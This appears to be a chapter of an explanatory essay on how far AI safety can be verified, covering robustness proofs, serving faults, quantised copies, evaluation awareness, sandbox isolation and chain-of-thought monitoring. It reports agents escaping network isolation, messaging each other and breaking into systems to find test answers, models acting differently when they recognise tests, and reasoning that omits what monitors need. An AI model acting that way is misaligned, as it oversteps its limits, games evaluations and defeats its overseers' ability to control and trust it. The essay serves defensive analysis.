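Larger and faster verifiers would not by themselves let us prove that a language model is safe. A robustness certificate covers only inputs close to one chosen input, so certifying a million requests would guarantee nothing about a request outside those small regions. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. In Murray's tests with the particle physics data, the certifier that assumed real arithmetic certified 83% of inputs, but only 63% were both certified and correctly classified, so it had certified a wrong answer as stable for about a fifth of the inputs.

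Measuring distance between inputs is a particular problem for text. A small change to every pixel rarely alters what a picture shows, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a paraphrase can change every word without changing the meaning. As one way around this, the developers of the competition's sentence classifiers took sentences on two subjects, such as questions asking whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated variations with the same meaning. A language model turned each variation into a list of numbers, which the developers shortened to 30 numbers. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the same class to every point in the smallest box containing all the variations.

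Such a proof could support a useful filter for a chatbot, but it covers only the small classifier, not the language model that turns sentences into numbers. A new paraphrase might fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a sentence with a different meaning might fall inside it.

Acceptable output is also much harder to specify for a chatbot than for a classifier. The model produces a long reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. To prove that no reply is harmful, someone would first have to define harm precisely enough for a verifier to check. This is also a central difficulty for proposals to guarantee the safety of whole AI systems.

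Some researchers have tried to prove how well a model performs across all its inputs, not just near one of them. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues did this for 151 very small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. The simplest proof would be to run the model on every possible list, but there are about 17 million lists of four numbers chosen from 64, and the total grows exponentially with length. Gross and colleagues instead studied how the models worked and used that to write much shorter proofs of a minimum accuracy.

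"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compares 102 strategies for proving lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. These proofs are closer to what a safety claim about a language model would need, because they cover more than the neighbourhood of one input. But picking the largest number has an exactly defined right answer, and even there the proofs had trouble with small errors that nobody could explain. A proof has to assume the worst case for each such error, and in a larger model these worst cases could add up to make the bound too weak to be useful.

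## From the tested model to the model people use

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, so developers run safety tests on the model and argue that if it passes, it will be safe when people use it. Even if the tests are thorough, this argument depends on people using the same model the developer tested, under the same conditions. In practice, the software that runs the model may differ, the weights may be a compressed copy, and the model may be able to distinguish a test from real use.

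### Faults in the serving software

In August and early September 2025, three faults made some replies from Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces all three to the software that serves the models to users.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August until a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people using the coding tool Claude Code had at least one misrouted message. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

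The second fault was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit. For example, a reply in English might contain Thai characters.

The third bug was in the compiled code that chooses tokens. The model calculated probabilities at 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Parts of the program could then disagree on the most likely token, and that token was sometimes dropped altogether. The compiler's default settings allow this conversion. As with many security bugs in compiled C, they rested on an assumption that the programmers had not made. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results,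 but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected two other models.

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial release to a small group. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a few wrong tokens had little effect on scores that were already noisy. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The token-selection bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on. The postmortem covers reply quality and doesn't report whether Claude refused fewer dangerous requests. But a refusal is also a series of tokens, so a fault that drops the most likely token could disrupt it too.

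Some differences between the model and the product are deliberate. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1, but with added classifiers, programs that flag certain kinds of request (*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, LessWrong). An earlier post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, an older model answers it. An outside tester who sends Fable 5 dangerous biology questions may therefore learn more about the classifiers and the older model than about Fable 5 itself.

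### The same request on a busy server

A model can also answer the same request differently without any malfunction, even at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks the most likely token. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

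A model that always picks the most likely token can still give different replies to the same prompt. Thinking Machines found that the main cause is variation in how many requests the server processes together. The size of this batch affects how the software divides up long sums, and computers round differently when they add numbers in a different order. Each result therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the server. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ. People often attribute these differences to the unpredictable order in which a chip's processors finish, but the calculation gives the same result whenever the server receives exactly the same set of requests.

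Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the new routines slowed a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the chips can also change replies. Reasoning models are the most sensitive, because a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of thought.

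Most of these differences are probably harmless, like giving the same birthplace under two names. But whether a model refuses a request at temperature zero depends on more than its weights, so if it is nearly evenly split between refusing and complying, one refusal in a test doesn't guarantee that it will refuse again.

### Compressed copies

People who run a chat model on a phone or laptop usually have a 4-bit copy rather than the weights the developer tested. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that third parties often make these copies with a single command, and that people usually check only whether the copy is still capable.

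Measurements of whether a copy is still safe vary widely. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the developer's own figures for a model with 501 billion weights. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, used human raters to judge a much smaller model. Kaya tested three models that were smaller still, and *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers models that reason before they answer. In the table below, a jailbreak prompt is one written to get around a model's safety training.

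| Model | Measure | Original | 4-bit copy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 88.5% | Reflection |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Replies that human raters judged safe | 90.6% | 90.8% | Kharinaev and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Jailbreak prompts that the model complied with | 45.0% | 34.8% | Kaya |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | Harmful replies after a compliant opening supplied by the tester | 18.0% | 24.2% | Kaya |
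| Reasoning model, short reasoning | Safety score on jailbreak prompts | 40% | 10% | *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* |

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses. It compared 51 versions of six models, including the originals. In nine versions, output quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A company that tested safety only if quality had dropped would have approved all nine. Seven of them used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed the refusal rate by more than three points when an AI judge counted the refusals.

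How a 4-bit method affects safety depends on the model. Kharinaev and colleagues found that the safest of three 4-bit methods for Llama 3.1 was the least safe for a Mistral model. It reduced the Mistral model's share of safe replies from 84.8% to 76.4%, according to an AI judge. Beam's 4-bit copy compresses only some parts of the network, though these hold most of the weights. This partial compression, or the model's size, may explain why Beam's refusals hardly changed. Reflection's figures also combine all areas of harm, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

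To find out why the direction varies, Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the weights might weaken refusals or whether the effect depends on the particular rounding errors. Kaya disturbed two models by the same amount as 4-bit rounding, but shuffled the errors or replaced them with random noise. On average, these versions behaved much like the originals. Doubling the real errors increased the effect, and reversing their sign reversed the estimated effect, although neither reversed version differed significantly from its original. The particular errors therefore seem to matter, but Kaya found no measure that predicts which copies will change. For example, a version of the Llama model with half the usual rounding error predicted text almost as well as the original, but its rate of complying with jailbreak prompts was 5.8 points lower.

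The 4-bit Llama model complied less often, but it also refused more harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks, so it was not better at recognising harm.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they count refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests both before and after compression, and a keyword search detects 80% of the original model's refusals. The measured refusal rate is then 72%. If the compressed model words its refusals differently and the search detects only 70% of them, the measured rate is 63%, so compression appears to lower the refusal rate by nine points even though the actual rate is unchanged.

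Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, found problems of this sort in eight models with fewer than two billion weights. Their first keyword list missed many refusals from one family of models because it didn't match curly apostrophes. After they corrected the search, 4-bit compression appeared to reduce refusals by 4.7 points. When they checked against labels from two human annotators, the rise in harmful compliance was only 2.6 points. They also cite Prasad and Pal (2026), who found that standard 4-bit compression made little difference to the safety of most models and that temperature mattered more.

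Single replies are an even poorer guide to the effect of compression. Kaya's 8-bit copies showed no significant change in the overall rate of harmful replies, but the verdict on whether a reply was harmful changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. A tester who finds one request that the original refuses and the copy answers therefore learns little unless many other prompts change in the same direction. With one 8-bit method, Abbas and colleagues found that rearranging a batch could change about as many answers as compression did.

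Eight-bit quantisation generally looks safer than four-bit where memory allows. But none of these results covers weights chosen to mislead a tester. As Kaya notes, Egashira and colleagues have shown that a model can be harmless at full precision and misbehave once quantised, like the image classifiers whose backdoors depended on rounding. Quantisation can also bring back knowledge that unlearning appeared to remove.

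### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Even an exact copy of the tested model may behave differently in use if it can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. Having this ability doesn't mean that a model thinks about testing unprompted or acts on what it concludes.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools.

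*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with newer models and a different set of 746 transcripts. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The paper also showed that the earlier method could mislead, because some models did better with different questions, and how test-like a real transcript seemed to every judge depended partly on which model had written it. Claude's conversations looked the most natural, including to other companies' models.

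Testers would soon catch a model that recognised 80% of tests and behaved well only in those, provided that the tests it missed were scattered at random. But some benchmarks are easy to recognise as a whole. Three of the newest models classified transcripts from these benchmarks as tests more than 83% of the time on average. A model could also behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested. On the other hand, Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, if the models answer honestly.

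Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model, show the effect on real safety tests. The company withheld the full results of one set of tests that put Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme situations, such as an opportunity for blackmail. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Willison (2025) quotes the card's conclusion about the results: "we do not trust it to be representative". A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 examines model activations for signs of this. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of training episodes in coding tasks that invited cheating showed hidden awareness of being graded. This awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work, not the code.

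Models that can recognise tests still misbehave in some of them. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty created by incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Li and colleagues point out that a model may even behave worse in a test because it realises its actions have no real consequences, so evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

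### Why test runs are not enough

"Behaves alike when tested and when deployed" is a hyperproperty, so test runs supply only half of the comparison needed to check it.

However, with the same weights and serving software, a model's behaviour depends only on its inputs. If test inputs had exactly the same distribution as inputs in real use, the model would behave the same way on average in both, even if it were disposed to behave differently when tested. It can treat the two differently only if something in the inputs reveals the test, such as an implausible story, a tidy file system or a question with an obvious marking scheme. Testers can therefore look for these cues and try to remove them.

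### Making tests more like use

Testing the exact build people will use catches problems caused by compression and many serving faults. Kaya recommends running each compressed copy and its original on the same prompts, along with an 8-bit copy to show how many replies change by chance. After its three faults, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems, because a routing fault may exist only there. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't test every copy other people make.

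Building tests from real conversations removes many of the signs of a test. In 2025, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having a new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that this does not erase the style of the model that wrote the original. Conversations that began with a Claude model still looked more natural than the others, even after the new model had rewritten up to nine messages. A new model might notice that another model had written its earlier replies. Ordinary conversations also rarely contain the extreme situations that worry developers most, and inventing those situations brings back the signs of a test.

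Monitoring after release shows how the deployed model behaves, so it can be compared with the tested one, but only once people are already using it. The misrouting began on 5 August, and Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, after users had complained for weeks. Complaints are a good way to find faults that annoy people, but someone who gets dangerous help from a model has no reason to report it.

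Researchers can also try to make a model less aware that it is being tested by steering it, which means adjusting its activations as it runs. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview by suppressing patterns linked to awareness of testing. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results, the model then cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, but steering had a limited effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat more resistant to misuse than it was.

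Steering has the same weakness as the original argument, because the steered model is not the one people use. Some of the extra cooperation might also come simply from disturbing the activations. Comparing steering with random disturbances of the same size, as Kaya did for rounding errors, could help rule that out. Methods for reading unspoken awareness also need testing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) provides a test bed, and in many of its settings a method based on Anthropic's approach did about as well as guessing.

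## Isolation: verified kernels and AI sandboxes

Developers can use tests to learn how a model behaves. Isolation is attractive for AI agents because it limits what a model can do regardless of its behavior. But a sandbox has to hold even when the program inside it is searching for a way out, so any escape routes its designers left out of their description matter a great deal.

### The confinement problem

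Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to keep that data from the program's owner. Even if the program can't send messages or write to the owner's files, it could encode the data in the bill it issues, or in which shared files it holds open at any moment. It could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, which another program on the same computer could detect as changes in the machine's speed.

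Lampson calls this last route a covert channel, meaning a channel not meant to carry information. The signal may be faint and noisy, but a suitable code can get data through reliably as long as the effect on the other program isn't zero.

A program could be confined by forbidding it to call any other program, but this is impractical because even reading a file involves the operating system. Lampson's more workable rule is that any program a confined program calls must also be confined or be trusted not to leak information. The operating system has to be trusted, so its designers must find and block every channel through which it could leak information. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

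A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its speed. How well this works depends on what needs protecting. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes, but the weights of a 140-gigabyte model would take about 35,000 years. An agent that wants the answer to a multiple-choice question needs only a couple of bits, which would take about two seconds.

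### What seL4 proves about isolation

The verified microkernel seL4 is the strongest case for isolation backed by proof. An operator can use it to divide a computer into partitions, each with its own programs and memory, under a policy that states which partitions may send information to which. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel enforces such a policy. They assumed that every program running after start-up is malicious and that these programs work together. They also assumed that the attacker knows everything, including all the code and the configuration, except the private contents of other partitions.

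The property they proved is a form of noninterference, stated for one step of the machine at a time. In simplified form, it reads:

If two machine states look the same to partition p and have the same schedule, they still look the same to p after the next step. When the running partition may send information to p, this guarantee also requires the two states to look the same to the running partition.

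So if the running partition may not send information to p, nothing it holds can affect what p sees.

The proof reaches the running kernel through several descriptions:

1. The abstract specification describes the effect of each request to the kernel but leaves out many details of how the kernel stores its data. Murray and colleagues proved the secrecy property for this description.
2. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, shows that the kernel's C code is a refinement of the specification.
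3. On some processors, automatic tools check that the compiled program matches the C code.

Refinement can break secrecy, so Murray and colleagues used a version of the property that refinement preserves. This version allows no unpredictability that a program outside the kernel can see. The original specification left some visible choices open, and in some cases the C code made them using data that the specification didn't mention. The project took 51 person-months, including about 23 to make the specification more exact and 26 for the secrecy proof. Even so, the team estimates that proving secrecy for the specification instead of the C code reduced the work roughly tenfold.

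Trying to prove secrecy also exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when its last reference disappears, so a partition that gives up its own reference might learn whether another partition still holds one. Murray and colleagues addressed this by adding the assumption that the operator stores a spare copy of each shared reference where no partition can delete it, so that no partition ever holds the last one.

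### What isolation on seL4 takes on trust

Some of seL4's published assumptions concern code that people have reviewed but not proved. The proof assumes that the start-up code brings the machine into the state where the proof begins. It also assumes that the way the assembly code manages the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data, doesn't affect what the kernel does. Finally, the proof relies on a list of conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. The team proved that the kernel meets these conditions, but the proof checker can't verify that the list is complete.

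Other assumptions concern hardware. The 2013 proof assumes that direct memory access is off, because a network card or disk with it can bypass the protections the kernel applies to programs. The proofs also assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

Murray and colleagues give an example of how the hardware model could fail. Suppose someone adapts seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small storage slots inside it). The kernel never reads them, and the programmer forgets to clear them when the system switches between partitions. One partition could then leave data there for the next. Since the model doesn't include these registers, the proof might still succeed despite an obvious leak.

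The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could flow, an assumption the seL4 team says is false. The theorem remains valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which include memory and registers but not fine-grained timing. Murray and colleagues knew of some timing channels when they published. For example, partitions shared caches, and a partition could run slightly past the end of its turn. They left each operator to deal with these channels because closing them reduces performance.

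### Spectre, Meltdown and time protection

The omission of timing became much more serious in January 2018, when researchers disclosed two groups of attacks, Spectre and Meltdown. Both exploit instructions that a processor runs early, sometimes before it has checked whether the program has permission to run them. These instructions leave traces in the cache that affect how long later operations take, so an attacker could time those operations to work out data that memory protection should have kept secret. With Meltdown, this included the operating system kernel's memory.

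The affected processors still produced the results specified in their instruction manuals. A proof that modelled the hardware from the manual therefore contained no error, and checking it more carefully would not have revealed the problem. People who wrote such proofs had long said that their models left out timing. After 2018 it was clear that the omitted timing effects could let one program read another's memory, as well as let cooperating programs signal to each other slowly.

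Operating systems already keep each program's memory separate. In 2019, Qian Ge and colleagues proposed that operating systems should also provide time protection, so that what one program does cannot affect how long another takes. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* explains that the kernel must either divide each hidden part of the processor that affects speed between programs or reset it before the next program's turn. Resetting can take longer when the previous program has left more to clear, so the kernel must also wait until a fixed time before starting the next program.

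Most hardware only partly supports this. The larger caches can be divided, but only into equal regions in fixed positions, which wastes memory. The smallest caches and the branch-prediction tables can't be divided, so the kernel has to clear them. Ge found that the x86 and Arm processors tested had no instructions for clearing many of these parts. Some couldn't be switched off either, so no operating system could have closed every channel on those chips. Waiting in software worked well in Ge's measurements, although none of the processors had hardware support for it.

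Researchers at the University of New South Wales and ETH Zürich have since worked on a RISC-V design that has the missing features. One instruction clears all the hidden state in a processor core and waits until a set time. The largest cache can be divided into regions of different sizes, and the kernel can clear each one separately. The seL4 team has stated these requirements formally and is adding them to its existing proofs. The team aims to prove that seL4 provides time protection on any hardware that meets the requirements, but the proof is unfinished. Even when complete, it will not cover chips without these features, including the ones Ge tested.

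Sison also describes a gap between the kernel and the programs that run on it. Verifying a program that runs on seL4 requires knowing exactly what each request to the kernel will do. The seL4 manual explains this in English, but nobody had proved that the abstract specification agrees with the manual. Proofs for a few motivating cases are almost complete. Until these and similar proofs exist, the theorem about the kernel and a theorem about a program that uses it can't be combined into one guarantee.

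### Checking which software is running

A proof about seL4 does not help a remote customer whose data is on a machine running something else. Hardware attestation lets the customer check that a genuine chip, with its protections on, loaded the expected software. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the software as it loads, then signs a report containing the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The report identifies the software but does not show that it is correct or that the operator has configured the surrounding network properly.

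Attestation also depends on the physical security of the machine, and Intel and AMD place physical attacks outside the scope of their protections. In 2025, in projects called WireTap and TEE.fail, academics with physical access to servers extracted keys used to sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key could forge a report that looks genuine. This exclusion may matter little to an AI company, which can guard its own data centre, but it matters more to a regulator checking that company remotely, because the company controls physical access to the servers.

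### How an AI sandbox differs

An ordinary AI sandbox combines several kinds of barrier. A container gives a program its own view of files and network connections but usually shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Network rules determine which connections either can make.

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, from 2024, describes isolation that relies on several parts. One set of rules limited what each account could do, and another limited the privileges of each job as it started. Network policies blocked all outgoing connections except those on an approved list. For some riskier tasks, OpenAI added gVisor, which provides extra isolation for containers.

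"This agent has no internet access" is therefore a claim about many components. It is true only if the rules are correct on every machine, stay correct after every change, and contain no exception that allows access to an unexpected destination. No published proof covers an arrangement like this, and usually there is no formal model to prove it about.

### The incidents at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how such a policy failed. In many training and testing environments, the company had given agents no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. But agents could download software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. From May 2026, some agents misused this service to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. In July, during cybersecurity tests, agents broke into parts of OpenAI's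 research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents were mostly trying to find the answers to their test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. This fits the earlier argument about search, since the agents that kept looking for other routes were those that had failed by the intended one.

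Staff had chances to stop this sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. One internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the download service and let the tests resume, and agents had regained internet access by 8 July. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July.

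A smaller failure followed on 20 September, when an agent doing a search task in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in network filtering. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described new network controls, designed so that one compromised job or service would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI had only begun to put these in place, and evidently they did not yet cover every route.

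Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. In October 2026, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and the company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded to the July incident by pausing research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It restarted each type of job only when it was safe to resume. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

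OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the arrangements that followed. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary from 日本時事新聞, lists three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits what a model may do, a virtual machine separates its job from the computer it runs on, and controls at the edge of the network cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Models practise searching and browsing on offline web pages.

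Taking the cluster offline probably improves security more than adding another filter would, because it removes the need for exceptions. A reviewer can check "nothing in this cluster connects to the internet" more easily than "agents can reach only this service, and nobody can misuse the service". The layers also help, but they help less if one fault can defeat several at once. OpenAI has tried to reduce that risk by removing vulnerable services that different jobs shared.

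OpenAI's strongest models now continually test its containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a Chinese report on these tests, explains that agents in separate virtual machines passed messages through the hardware they shared, as Lampson's confined program could. In most of these tests, the researchers had suggested the channel or supplied the code for using it, so the results are evidence that the agents could do this when asked, but not that they would do it unprompted.

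OpenAI can also halt research jobs centrally. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and stops it if the system itself fails. The halt happens in the software that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function.

The 35 seconds start when someone decides to use the switch, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September, monitoring software flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster switch would have made little difference to that delay unless someone had decided to use it sooner.

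### What a verified kernel would have changed

A fault in an isolation mechanism lets a program do something the rules forbid. A configuration fault means the rules permit something the operator didn't want. Kernel proofs deal mainly with mechanisms, and the 2026 incidents involved both kinds of fault.

Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, adds an example of a weak mechanism. He criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the download service in July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. The table gives a rough judgement of how far a kernel like seL4 could have addressed each weakness.

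| Weakness | Where it lay | Would a verified kernel have closed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could use a service that had its own internet connection | Configuration | No, because the rules allowed both connections |
| Agents meant to work alone shared a place to leave messages | Configuration | Only if the operator had separated their storage |
| Security flaws in the download service | A program running above the kernel | No, though it could have limited the damage |
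| A known Linux kernel flaw that nobody had repaired | Isolation mechanism | Probably, if the proofs rule out flaws of that kind |
| The gap in network filtering in September | Configuration | No |
| Messages through shared hardware in tests | Hardware details missing from the kernel's model | Not without time protection |

The first row was central to the July incident, and a proof like seL4's would not have helped. Suppose a policy allows A to send information to B, and B to send it to C, but does not allow A to send it to C directly. seL4's theorem then guarantees that information from A can reach C only through B. If A is the agent, B the download service and C the internet, that guarantee would have held throughout the incident. Security therefore depended on the download service, which was neither confined nor trustworthy. By Lampson's rule, it should have been one or the other.

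Using seL4 might still have helped indirectly, because its operators have to write the policy as a precise map of permitted flows. A reviewer could then have traced the paths from the agents through the service to the internet, and from one agent through the service to another. But a company can draw such a map without a verified kernel and use software to search it for indirect paths. As a precaution against the July incident, this would have taken much less work than replacing the kernel, though it would have helped only if the map matched the network as it actually ran.

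Moving an AI training cluster to seL4 would also be difficult. The 2013 secrecy proof covers a computer with a single processor, on which the partitions take fixed turns and the links between them never change. Training clusters have thousands of processors and start and stop sandboxes constantly. The proof would cover at most the kernel on each machine, so other controls would have to protect the network between machines. Agents could keep many of their usual tools, because a partition can run an entire copy of Linux.

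The case for verified isolation mechanisms becomes stronger as operators fix their configurations. An agent that can no longer escape through a permitted service has more reason to attack the virtual machine, and OpenAI's own tests found escapes at that level. A small, verified layer beneath the virtual machines would leave fewer places where such a flaw could occur.

Even perfect containment would cover only part of the time a model is in use. Before OpenAI releases a model, its staff use it outside the isolated research environment, and it can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, and at this stage it relies less on isolation and more on classifiers, monitoring and the model's own dispositions.

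## Monitors and data filters: what they read and what they miss

Developers depend heavily on monitors once a model is working outside a sandbox. A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's text, actions or internal states and flags what looks unsafe. A data filter removes unsuitable examples before a model trains on them. Both rely on the assumption that whatever matters for safety is visible in the representation they read, such as a transcript, a set of activations or a training example.

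If a safe run and an unsafe run produce exactly the same text, any monitor that reads only text must classify them the same way. However capable it is, it will either miss the unsafe run or raise a false alarm about the safe one. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways in which monitoring of written reasoning can fail. The text may leave out the relevant information, the text may express it in a way others can't easily understand, or the monitor may make the wrong prediction even though the text states it clearly. A more capable monitor will misread less and may decipher obscure text, but it can't recover information that the text leaves out.

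### Written reasoning and faithfulness

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is faithful if it includes the factors that influenced the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that an expert favours a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

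*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights on the same six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models mentioned the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases, and the rate depended more on model family and training method than on size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers, so a monitor that read only the answers would have missed most of them.

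These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also objects to counting mentions at all, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. Counting mentions can also err in the other direction, since a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning.

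Monitoring may still work when a model's chain of thought has low faithfulness. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is not fully faithful, but any monitor that knows the same fact can follow it. Guan and colleagues therefore measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour from what it reads.

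### Why hard tasks may need written reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for reading chains of thought despite these gaps. The case is partly practical. When models cheat or sabotage a task, their reasoning often shows it, in phrases such as "Let's hack", so monitors that read the reasoning can catch misbehaviour they would miss from actions alone.

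The other part concerns the transformer, the design that nearly all leading models use. A transformer produces each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use work done for earlier tokens, but only results from lower layers. To use a result from the top layer at the bottom again, the model must write it as a token and read it back. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can carry out without writing. If planning a serious attack takes more steps than that, some of the planning must appear in the chain of thought.

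Korbak and colleagues conclude that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour, but a clean chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety. The text might contain only the harmless part of the work, and some harmful actions need little reasoning in the first place. The model might also use words in a sense that nobody else can decode, though current models mostly use them as people do.

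Training can also weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. A reward for short reasoning may remove steps that a monitor needs, and a reward for reasoning that looks good may teach the model to write what its grader likes. OpenAI tries to avoid grading chains of thought for this reason, but it has graded some by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's investigation found no substantial harm to monitorability, and that this evidence removed about 80% of the reviewer's added concern.

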